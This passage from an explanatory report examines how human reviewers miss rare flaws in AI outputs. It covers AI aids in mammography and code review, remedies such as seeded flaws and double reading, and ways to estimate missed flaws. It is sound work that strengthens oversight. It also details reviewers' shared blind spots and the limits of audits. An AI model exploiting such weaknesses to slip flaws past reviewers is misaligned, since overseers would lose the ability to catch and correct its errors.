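The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists. The rate of cancers that appeared later, meaning those diagnosed before the next screening or within two years, was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

The rise in the hit rate may exaggerate the benefit. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group might have taken more than two years to cause symptoms, or might never have caused any, and chance may account for others. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. Even so, the result is strong because radiologists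 did much less reading, with no sign that they missed more cancers.

MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the trial's selection of mammograms for a second reader. Other studies come closer to testing marks alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. Cancer detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopies, which tested software that highlights possible growths. The software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

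Regular use of AI may erode some of the skill reviewers need when the aid fails, an effect that such trials don't measure. In a before-and-after study also cited by Sánchez, doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI use became routine, though the study's design can't rule out other causes.

### Advice before or after the reviewer's own judgement

If reviewers search first and see the aid's marks afterwards, the marks can't cut short their first search. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier laboratory study by Kunar in which people detected cancers best in this order. In the circle experiment, if showing the circles later raised the hit rate for uncircled targets from 42% back to 63%, without lowering it for circled ones, the overall hit rate would rise by about five percentage points. But people would have to search every display without help first, so they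 would lose much of the time the circles saved.

Advice can also influence people more when they see it early. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of products affected people's ratings more when they appeared before other users' reviews than after them. The users' reviews were not more influential when they came first. The study was about shopping, not error detection, but reading an AI verdict first could sway a reviewer in the same way.

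Later advice still influences reviewers who decide first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average, and gave its advice more weight under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI and the pathologist are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, so this is not necessarily a bias. Recording the first estimate at least shows how far the reviewer moved after seeing the advice.

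AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that radiologists read each scan unaided and write down their impression before seeing the AI's. In the study behind this advice, six radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a heat map of suspicious areas. The recommendation is plausible, but the study did not compare AI advice given before a decision with advice given after one.

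A stricter version hides the AI's opinion from the radiologist until both have decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read the mammograms without knowing the AI's results. A consensus meeting could then consider cases that only the AI had flagged. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

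People may not like waiting to see an AI's review, even though that order is safer. In a field experiment at the company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred an AI review that appeared at the start to one they could request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show whether they caught more bugs that way.

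### AI critics for text and code

The most detailed experiment on AI help with code review is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-nine developers reviewed small programs into which the researchers had inserted problems, from confusing structure to logic errors. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, the researchers wrote a review listing every inserted problem and presented it to the developers as automatically generated.

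The median review found 50% of the inserted problems, with or without GPT-4's help. GPT-4 had found 42% on its own, so developers who started from its list added little. They kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. If developers had first found half of the problems themselves and then added GPT-4's correct findings, the total would have been about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58), assuming the two sets of findings were statistically independent. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after the manual one.

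Developers given the complete list usually kept all of it and so reported every inserted problem. This shows the benefit of an excellent critic, but because the list contained no false criticisms, it doesn't show whether developers would have rejected them. Neither kind of AI review saved time. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes from scratch, 56 with GPT-4's list and 57 with the complete list, though these differences were not statistically reliable.

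Workplace results are also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an industrial study of 4,335 code changes. Developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and the changes took longer to close on average.

An AI critic that finds more bugs may also report more that do not exist. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues showed in 2024 that CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported nonexistent ones. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that the combination did not outperform the model overall. People contributed mainly by rejecting false criticisms.

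Jain and colleagues ran experiments at Google DeepMind in which people checked facts in sentences written by its Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers varied which parts of this work people saw, and focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant judged 60.5% of these correctly, while unaided people judged 69.3% correctly.

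People who saw only the search results and quotations scored 73.3% overall, higher than unaided people. When the assistant's verdict, which they did not see, was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, so the evidence did no detectable harm. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so their overall score was close to that of unaided people.

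AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a similar trade-off in a study of chest imaging. Better explanations from a language model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions but more likely to accept its wrong ones. A persuasive explanation helps only when the advice is right, while a quotation from a source gives the reader something to check.

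The benefit of showing evidence did not last in the fact-checking experiments. As people gained practice, their unaided accuracy across all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then made no reliable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together made people less accurate. The scores are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the assistance reduced missed falsehoods or false alarms.

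Critics have improved since these experiments. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of planted errors and all the models together caught 83.3%. Using several critics should therefore leave fewer flaws unmarked, though it may also give reviewers more false criticisms to reject. Litvak did not measure false criticisms.

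In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where information had disappeared from the paper. People may also find omissions hard to catch, so a reviewer who treats a critic's list as complete could miss them too.

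## Which remedies reduce missed flaws

Instead of adding an AI critic, a company can try to change what its reviewers expect, how much effort they make or what question they answer. Researchers have tested such remedies mostly on tasks where people, often students, search images. A lower miss rate alone doesn't show that a remedy works well, because people can catch more flaws by flagging more items.

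The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d' of 2 and a c of 1, catches half of the 10 flaws in 1,000 items and wrongly flags 23 sound ones. If a remedy lowers c to 0.5, the hit rate rises to Φ(0.5), or 69%, and the false alarm rate to Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. The reviewer then catches about two more flaws and raises about 44 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm. A remedy that raises d' can catch more flaws without adding false alarms.

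### Fictitious threats at airports

A seeded flaw is a known flaw that someone deliberately places in the review stream. Many airports do something similar with threat image projection, the type of software that Buser and colleagues used to insert threats into X-rays of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't find the fictitious threat within a set time gets a message that they missed it. Messages also appear when the screener finds the threat or raises an alarm that no projected image caused.

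Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, but it may also improve detection directly by making threats seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. However, the improvement could come from training rather than from threats seeming more common. The US government also classifies performance data from the system, so outside researchers can't easily check how well it works.

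Projected images can also contain visible artefacts. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examines these artefacts. A screener who learned to recognise them would do well on fictitious threats without getting better at finding real ones.

### Do seeded targets help people find real ones?

Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in two blocks of 250 displays. Ten per cent of these displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on any of the 250. One block also included 50 extra displays with feedback, which circled any T in red after the student answered. For 50 students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered through the block. The other 52 students saw the extra displays together, halfway through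 the block, and half of these contained a T.

Both versions helped students find more of the real Ts (p < 0.001), and the false alarm rate stayed below 2.2% throughout. Students also took 8% longer to decide that a display had no T. The scattered targets raised overall prevalence from 10% to 25% (75 of the 300 displays).

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers varied how the 50 seeded targets were split between Ts and Os. The table shows how much the hit rate for a letter rose, in standard deviations.

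| Share of seeded targets that were this letter | Rise in hit rate for real targets |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never seeded. Overall prevalence doubled from 20% to 40% in that condition, but the unseeded letter fell from 10% of displays to 7.5%. As with the players of Airport Scanner, detection seems to depend more on how often each kind of target appears than on how often targets appear in general.

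The third experiment used eye tracking to find out why. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 shapes, with one letter making up 80% of the seeded targets. Seeding raised the hit rate for real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. When there was no target, students looked at about 17 shapes with or without seeding, but seeding led them to look first at shapes that resembled the more common seeded letter. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably.

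In the fourth experiment, 81 students did a similar task, and about half of them got feedback on the seeded targets. Seeding raised the overall hit rate for real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. The rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter seeded more often, while the smaller rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be due to chance. The benefit of seeding did not differ reliably between students with and without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making targets seem more common.

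They still recommend feedback, because students who received it had an average hit rate of 75.1%, compared with 68.0% for those who didn't. But these averages include the block without seeded targets, in which nobody got feedback, so some of the difference may come from one group being better at the task.

Feedback on seeded targets differs from feedback on every item, which is associated with a larger low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback only when targets are frequent use the items with feedback to judge how common targets are overall. This could also explain why the blood-cell labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their feedback images were cancerous.

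### Flaws that nobody thought to seed

A company that seeds wrong dates and invented citations may teach its reviewers to check dates and citations. If seeding raises the hit rate for those kinds of flaws by eight percentage points, and they make up half of all real flaws, the overall hit rate rises by only four points. It could rise by less, or fall, if those checks leave reviewers less time to look for other flaws. The students did not get reliably worse at finding the unseeded letter, but checking a claim takes far longer than looking at one more letter.

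Seeding might help more widely if people learn to look for a whole category. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) in which people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. But seeing a water bottle in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues think that showing screeners a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prepare them for weapons in general, but they have not tested this.

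The important categories of flaws in AI outputs are often defined by meaning rather than appearance. A wrong date and a wrong diagnosis are both false statements, but they look different and require different checks. Until someone tests whether seeding one helps reviewers find the other, it is safer to assume that seeding works only for flaws that resemble the seeded ones. A company can collect examples of its system's past mistakes, but these won't prepare reviewers for a new kind of mistake.

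Seeding also adds work. If a share p of real items are flawed and the company wants reviewers to see flaws in a share P of all items, the number of seeded items it needs for each real one is

(P − p) / (1 − P)

If 1% of real items are flawed, raising the share of flawed items that reviewers see to 10% takes one seeded flawed item for every 10 real ones, and raising it to 50% takes almost one for every real item. The company also has to make sure that nobody uses a seeded item that a reviewer approves.

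The closest evidence on AI outputs comes from the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed more hidden flaws after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The improvement may have come from the feedback, from practice, or from both.

### When seeding raises false alarms

Becker's students rarely raised false alarms because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it. Chen and Howe tested seeding with harder images, to see whether breast screening could replace the second reader with seeded cases. The time saved would let one radiologist read both the real and the seeded images.

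Fourteen observers searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a faint target. In one condition, two observers examined each image. In the other, one observer examined each image, and seeded targets raised prevalence to 44%, which takes about 71 seeded images for every 100 real ones. Other participants reviewed disagreements in the first condition and possible targets in the second.

Seeding probably produced more hits when the target was a letter T, though perhaps more false alarms too. Hits also seemed to increase when the target was a blurred disc that resembled a tumour, but the false alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%. Sensitivity (d') was about the same as with two observers, so Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial. The experiment was small, and the observers had no medical training.

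Other researchers have inserted short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. In the 2007 experiments, people searched 1,000 simulated bags at 2% prevalence, with ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a target. They missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than during the bursts, but they raised more false alarms and d' stayed about the same. Later studies with cytologists and airport screeners found that bursts also improved d'. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen items, so the bursts have to be frequent.

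These results suggest that seeding causes fewer false alarms when reviewers can easily confirm a suspicion. If running a test settles whether a program is wrong, a more suspicious reviewer will run more tests but should not reject much more sound code. False alarms are likely to rise when the reviewer has to judge whether an answer is misleading.

Chen and Howe told their observers about the seeded targets because they thought deceiving professional radiologists would be impossible. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported noticing the added mammograms, but those made up less than 1% of the cases. A rise from 4% to 44% would be much harder for reviewers to overlook.

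### False feedback and motivation

A company can also make reviewers more careful by telling them that they miss too much. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tested this in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* with 60 people who had no training in reading mammograms. Each person searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. During breaks, two groups were shown invented figures about their performance. One group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%, and the other read that they were missing only about 16.5%. A third group got no feedback.

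People who got bad feedback missed fewer cancers than those who got none, but they raised more false alarms. Their criterion was lower, and their d' did not differ reliably. They also took longer to decide that a mammogram was clear. Good feedback did not detectably change performance, although people who got it rated their own effort highest. Those who got bad feedback rated theirs lowest, so self-reported effort was a poor guide to how many cancers people found.

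In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues told participants that their miss rate and false alarm rate were both too high. The researchers hoped this would reduce both errors, but false alarms rose and misses did not fall reliably. One would expect this if people can easily change how readily they flag items but can't get better at recognising cancer just because someone asks them to.

Misinforming reviewers is also hard to justify at work. Someone who wrongly believes they miss 40% of flaws may fear for their job, and can't judge how much more careful to be. If reviewers discover the deception, they will have good reason to distrust honest feedback too. A company could instead tell reviewers how many seeded flaws they missed, though Kunar and colleagues did not test whether true feedback works as well.

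Explaining why the work matters is more promising because it requires no deception. In the last experiment, 20 people read a passage about how wrong diagnoses harm patients and how careful searching might help save lives. Another 20 read neutral facts about breast screening. The first group missed fewer cancers (p < 0.01), with no detectable rise in false alarms. They also spent longer on mammograms that showed no cancer.

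A signed pledge to search carefully reduced misses when people looked for letters (p = 0.017) but made no detectable difference when they looked for cancers (p = 0.58). Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may already have been highly motivated to find cancers, but the last experiment shows they still had room to improve. With only 20 people in each group, chance could explain why the pledge seemed to work in one task and not the other. None of the experiments shows whether a pledge or a passage would still help after months of routine work.

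### A second human reader

If two people review the same output independently and either can flag it, a flaw gets through only when both miss it. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws would together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If each wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, together they would wrongly flag almost 10%, unless they discuss disagreements or a third person settles them.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. According to Chen and Howe, pairs of searchers in the 2007 experiments missed about as many targets as the better searcher did alone. But Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips (2021) found that double reading reduced misses of rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite the 2007 experiments as evidence that double reading does not reduce the low-prevalence effect, while Kunar and colleagues cite them as evidence that it does.

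Differences between targets may explain some of the conflict. *Errors in visual search* (2024) reports that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random, while people miss more of the faint ones consistently. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of flaws, including 10% that are so obscure that everyone misses them. Of every 100 flaws, the reviewer misses 20 of the other 90, or 22%. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce those 20 misses to 4.4. Together they would miss 14.4% of all flaws, compared with 9% if all misses were random.

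Data from breast screening also suggest that readers tend to miss the same cancers. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compares the two methods for 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers (94.8%) and single reading found 137 (87.8%), which implies a total of 156. Double reading therefore found 11 of the 19 cancers that single reading missed, or 58%. If readers' errors had been independent and nobody had overruled a correct second opinion, double reading would have found about 88% of those 19.

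Double reading led to only 44 more recalls, partly because readers settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. But it took 28,636 more readings, or about 2,600 for each extra cancer found. For AI outputs, a second reading makes sense mainly once every important output has had a first one. A reviewer who catches 70% of flaws will find up to 70 in unchecked outputs that contain 100. If an equally good colleague has already checked those outputs and fixed the flaws they found, the reviewer will find at most 21.

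### Remedies that mostly failed

Forcing people to take longer has not reliably helped. In the 2007 experiments, "speeding tickets" for fast answers slowed people down, but *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that accuracy, d' and the criterion did not change.

Dividing the task into smaller parts did not help either. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split the objects in each display into two sets, separated in space or time, but the low-prevalence effect persisted.

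Peltier and Becker tried showing people which parts of a picture they had already searched. Most of their experiments used crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which readers look for one character. Waldo appeared in 10% of the scenes. In some versions, a grey cover lifted from each area when the person looked at it. In others, an area turned grey once they had looked at it and moved on.

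| Task and type of help | Hit rate without help | Hit rate with help | False alarms without help | False alarms with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, cover lifts where people look | 65% | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| Waldo, areas turn grey after people look | 66% | 53% | 9% | 10% |
| Waldo, cover lifts automatically, area by area | 71% | 59% | 22% | 27% |
| T among Ls, areas turn grey after people look | 35% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
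| T among Ls, cover lifts where people look | 35% | 37% | 2% | 6% |

Only the first version helped, and the next two made people significantly worse. Peltier and Becker think greying out an area discouraged people from returning to it, even if they had examined only one of the many figures there. People returned to 13% of areas with this help and 30% without it. In the letter search, each area contained only one letter, but the help still made no reliable difference. Drew and Williams (2017) ran six further experiments in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* and reached the same conclusion.

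Code review tools that mark files as "viewed" could create a similar problem. The mark shows that someone opened the file, not that they tested what the code does.

A remedy can also reduce misses without reducing the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people found more targets while being filmed, but the gap in detection rates between rare and common targets remained. An employer may still want the extra detections, though few reviewers would welcome constant filming.

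### Asking for the most suspicious item

A change of instructions removed the low-prevalence effect in laboratory experiments. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the object that looked most like the target in every display, whether or not the target was present. Across three experiments with 125 adults in total, they found a strong effect with normal instructions and no detectable effect with the new ones.

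Reviewers who are asked which item is most suspicious can't answer "nothing here", so they have no reason to give up early. They also don't need a criterion, because they only have to compare the items with one another. Suppose an AI answer contains ten statements, one of them false, and a reviewer with a d' of 2 picks the most suspicious. If the false statement arouses suspicion x, each true statement seems less suspicious with probability Φ(x), and all nine do with probability Φ(x)⁹. Averaged over x, the reviewer's chance of picking the false statement is 67%. This figure doesn't depend on how many answers contain a false statement.

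However, the reviewer also picks a statement from every sound answer. If 1% of answers are flawed, 99 of every 100 picks would be false alarms, and someone would have to decide which picks to act on.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) asked participants to click on the most T-like object and then added a yes-or-no question about whether it was really a T. When Ts were rare, people were less likely to accept a real T as one. The same thing happened with videos of road traffic. People found the most hazardous place equally well whether hazards were rare or common, but they were less likely to say that a driver would need to respond when hazards were rare. The yes-or-no question again required people to set a criterion, and they set it higher when targets were rare.

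A check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement might avoid this problem. A reviewer could pick the statement most likely to be false and look it up, or pick the riskiest line of code and test it. The reviewer would then flag the output only if the check found a flaw. This would add a check to every output, and it would miss flaws in anything the reviewer didn't pick.

The table compares the remedies. The last column covers only the studies discussed here.

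| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Tested on AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws | Hit rate up 6 to 8 points in letter searches, but only for targets like the seeded ones | Extra items to review; more false alarms when flaws are hard to confirm | Only indirectly, in the programming study |
| False feedback about misses | Fewer misses in one experiment, none fewer in another | More false alarms; deception | No |
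| Explaining why the work matters | Fewer misses in one small experiment | A few minutes | No |
| Signed pledge | Helped with letters but not mammograms | A few minutes | No |
| Second human reader | Laboratory studies conflict; hit rate 7 points higher in breast screening | Twice the reading, plus time to settle disagreements | No |
| Forced delay | Mixed | Slower review | No |
| Split displays | No clear benefit | Extra steps | No |
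| Showing what people have searched | Helped once, harmed twice, no effect twice | Eye tracking in most versions | No |
| Asking for the most suspicious item | Removed the effect until people had to answer yes or no | A suspect to check in every item | No |

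## How to design a review process and estimate what it misses

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a month, and 50 of them are flawed. One reviewer reads every output, catches 70% of the flaws and wrongly flags 3% of the sound outputs. The reviewer therefore catches 35 flaws, misses 15 and raises about 299 false alarms. The assumed 70% hit rate is better than in most of the tests with planted flaws.

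The company's records would show about 334 flags and 9,666 approvals. If someone checked the flags, the company would learn that 35 were right, but the records would not reveal the other 15 flaws. The company therefore has to reduce misses and find a way to estimate how many there are.

### A second reviewer

The company could add a second reviewer with the same hit and false alarm rates and let either one flag an output. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 15 flaws that the first one missed, so 4.5 escape. False alarms nearly double, to about 588.

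Now suppose that 10 of the 50 flaws are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because spotting them takes knowledge that neither has. Each reviewer still catches 35 flaws, which is 87.5% of the other 40. The chance that both miss a given one of those 40 is 0.125 × 0.125, or 1.6%, so about 0.6 escape. With the 10 invisible flaws, the total missed is about 10.6. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce this only to 10.1.

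A different kind of check could do better even if it caught fewer flaws overall. For example, if a specialist or an automated test caught half of all flaws and was as likely to catch the ten hidden ones as any others, it would catch half of the 15 flaws that the first reviewer missed. The table assumes that the second check covers only the 9,666 outputs the first reviewer approved.

| Second check | Flaws that escape | Extra outputs checked per extra flaw caught |
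|---|---|---|
| Similar reviewer, independent misses | 4.5 | about 920 |
| Similar reviewer, ten flaws invisible to both | 10.6 | about 2,200 |
| Different check that catches half of all flaws | 7.5 | about 1,300 |

When ten flaws are invisible to both reviewers, the different check needs a hit rate of only about 30% to beat the similar reviewer. Mammogram readers also tend to miss the same cancers, so a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers' misses are independent. Once one person has read an output, a check that uses different knowledge or a different method is probably more useful than another similar reader. For code, that could mean running the program instead of reading it again.

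The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions that seriously affect individuals' rights. But two people who decide separately can still miss the same flaws, especially if they have had the same training. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends occasionally bringing in outside experts because they lack the familiarity that makes people complacent. This advice is untested, and outsiders who read the outputs the way the regular reviewers do may overlook the same problems.

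### Estimating misses with seeded flaws

The EDPS checklist suggests measuring oversight performance by how many errors people detect and how often they override the system. The override rate is easy to collect but is a poor measure of missed flaws. The reviewer in the example flags 3.3% of outputs. Someone who flagged 3.3% at random would have the same override rate but would catch, on average, fewer than two of the 50 flaws.

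Seeding gives a direct estimate of the hit rate. If the company adds 100 known flaws and the reviewer catches 70, the estimate is 70%. With n seeded flaws and a measured hit rate h, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[h × (1 − h) / n]

which is 9 percentage points here. Dividing the 35 real flaws caught by the hit rate gives an estimate of 50 real flaws in total. A hit rate anywhere from 61% to 79% would put the total between 44 and 57, so between 9 and 22 flaws escaped. If the company wants a separate hit rate for each of five kinds of flaw, it has only 20 seeds for each, and the margin grows to about 20 points.

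With 500 seeds, the overall margin of error shrinks to 4 points, but prevalence rises from 0.5% to about 5% (550 flawed outputs in 10,500). Seeding raised the hit rate by six to eight points in the letter searches by Becker and colleagues. If it had the same effect here, a measured hit rate of 70% could mean 62% to 64% in ordinary work, and reviewers would miss 18 to 19 of the 50 unseeded flaws instead of 15.

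This is mainly a problem if the company seeds for a month and then stops. If it always seeds at the same rate, it measures reviewers under their normal working conditions. It could also spread the seeds over more months, because the margin of error depends on the number of seeds, not their share of the outputs. Ten seeds a month would raise prevalence only to 0.6% and yield 100 results in ten months, though the reviewers or the AI system might change in that time.

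A harder problem is making the seeds resemble real flaws. If the people who write the seeds share the reviewer's blind spot, they will include only the kinds of flaws the reviewer tends to notice. The reviewer will catch 87.5% of the seeds, and from the 35 real flaws found, the company will estimate a total of 40 (35 / 0.875). It will conclude that the reviewer missed five, when the true number is 15. Flaws that customers reported after review make better seeds because a reviewer has already missed them, but they still don't represent flaws that nobody has noticed.

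Authorities also disagree about whether to seed errors during real work. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, proposes a "forced error" mode in which a system produces wrong outputs to test the people overseeing it. It would allow this only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause a real error. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't harm anyone or make the reviewers perform worse.

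AESIA's restriction is safer, but it makes the measurement less realistic. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers when they knew they were being tested. A company could instead add seeded outputs to real work if its software reliably blocks each one after the reviewer decides, much as airport software reveals a fictitious threat. This would be hard to do with an agent's actions, because the seeded command must look real but have no effect.

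### Estimating misses from two reviewers

Comparing two reviewers' results can also give an estimate of how many flaws both missed, without using seeded flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Let N be the unknown total number of flaws. The first reviewer catches n₁ of them, the second catches n₂, and m are caught by both. If the second reviewer is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the first one did, the share m / n₁ should be about the same as the share n₂ / N. Rearranging gives

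N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the reviewers' misses are independent, each reviewer catches 35 flaws and they have 24.5 in common on average. The formula gives 35 × 35 / 24.5 = 50, which is the correct total. Together the reviewers have found 45.5 different flaws, so the company would rightly conclude that 4.5 remain.

If ten flaws are invisible to both reviewers and each catches 35 of the other 40, they have about 30.6 catches in common (40 × 0.875 × 0.875). The estimate is then 35 × 35 / 30.6 = 40, which omits the ten invisible flaws. The reviewers have found 39.4 flaws between them, so the company would think that fewer than one remains when 10.6 do. The more blind spots the reviewers share, the more the estimate understates the number of flaws that remain.

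The reviewers' disagreement rate, which the EDPS suggests recording, would not reveal that both were missing the same flaws. The two would disagree on about 6.0% of outputs if their misses were independent and 5.9% if ten flaws were invisible to both, because most disagreements are about sound outputs that only one reviewer flagged.

Adding a different kind of check can improve both the review and the estimate. If the check catches 25 of the 50 flaws and is equally likely to catch any of them, an average of 17.5 will also be among the first reviewer's 35, and the formula gives 35 × 25 / 17.5 = 50. The estimate is correct even though the first reviewer has a blind spot. But if the check specialises in what the reviewer misses, the estimate will be too high. For example, if it catches all ten hidden flaws and 15 of the other 40, the overlap falls to about 13 and the estimate rises to about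 67.

The company must also confirm which flags are real flaws before using the formula. Each reviewer raises about 334 flags, mostly false alarms, and the two would share about 33. Putting these unconfirmed counts into the formula would give an estimate of more than 3,300 flaws instead of 50.

### Checking a sample of approved outputs

Another method is to check a random sample of approved outputs more thoroughly than usual. Unlike seeding, this can reveal kinds of flaw that nobody expected. But missed flaws are hard to find this way because only 15 of the 9,666 approved outputs contain one.

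The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. A 10% sample of the approved outputs would contain an average of 1.5 of the 15 missed flaws and have a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of containing none. Even if reviewers had missed 28 flaws, that chance would be 5%. One month's audit that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that reviewers miss few, though combined results from several months are stronger evidence.

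The table compares the methods when ten flaws are invisible to ordinary reviewers. It gives average estimates and omits their large margins of error.

| Method | Estimated flaws that escape | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding with visible kinds of flaw | 5 | 15 |
| Overlap between two similar reviewers | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Sample of approvals, checked by a similar reviewer | 4.4 | 15 |
| Sample of approvals, checked by a method that finds every flaw | 15 | 15 |

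No method finds every flaw, but a company can use a much slower check on a small sample than it could on all 10,000 outputs. For instance, a specialist could look up every factual claim in each sampled answer.

### Sending reviewers only the suspect outputs

An automatic filter can reduce how much reviewers read by sending them only the outputs that seem risky. Suppose it selects 1,000 outputs containing 40 of the 50 flaws. Prevalence among these is 4%, eight times as high as before. If the reviewer's hit and false alarm rates stay the same, they catch 28 flaws and raise only 29 false alarms. But 22 flaws still escape, because the reviewer misses 12 and the filter doesn't select the other 10.

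That is worse than the 15 that escape when the reviewer reads everything, but it takes a tenth of the reading. If the reviewer has time for only 1,000 outputs, they would catch just 3.5 flaws in a random selection, instead of 28. The company could also use some of the time saved for a second reviewer. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, together they would miss 3.6 of the 40 flaws in the selected outputs, so 13.6 would escape in total. That is slightly better than one person reading all 10,000 outputs, and it takes a fifth of the reading.

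However, the reviewer's rates may change. Higher prevalence and more time per output should help the reviewer catch more flaws, but sound outputs that look risky to a filter may also look wrong to a person, which would make them harder to tell from flawed ones.

The filter may also miss the same flaws as the reviewers. If the ten flaws it passes are ones that reviewers can't see, reviewers will catch 35 of the 40 they receive, as many as if they had read everything. The filter then adds no missed flaws, but the company may wrongly conclude from this that the filter passes only sound outputs.

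No one sees the outputs that the filter passes unless someone also checks a random sample of them. In the example, the filter passes 9,000 outputs, ten of which have flaws. A random sample of 500 has a 56% chance of containing none of the ten, so one month's sample can't show how many flaws the filter usually misses. It can warn of a serious breakdown, because if the filter started to pass 40 flaws a month, the sample would have a 90% chance of containing at least one. Sampling again requires a check that can recognise the flaws.

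The company could mix these 500 outputs with the suspect ones without telling reviewers which are which. Reviewers would then judge both the same way, but prevalence would fall from 4% to 2.7%.

### How selection can change people's judgement

In learning to defer, an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a person. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies how this approach affects the mix of cases people receive and how well people judge them.

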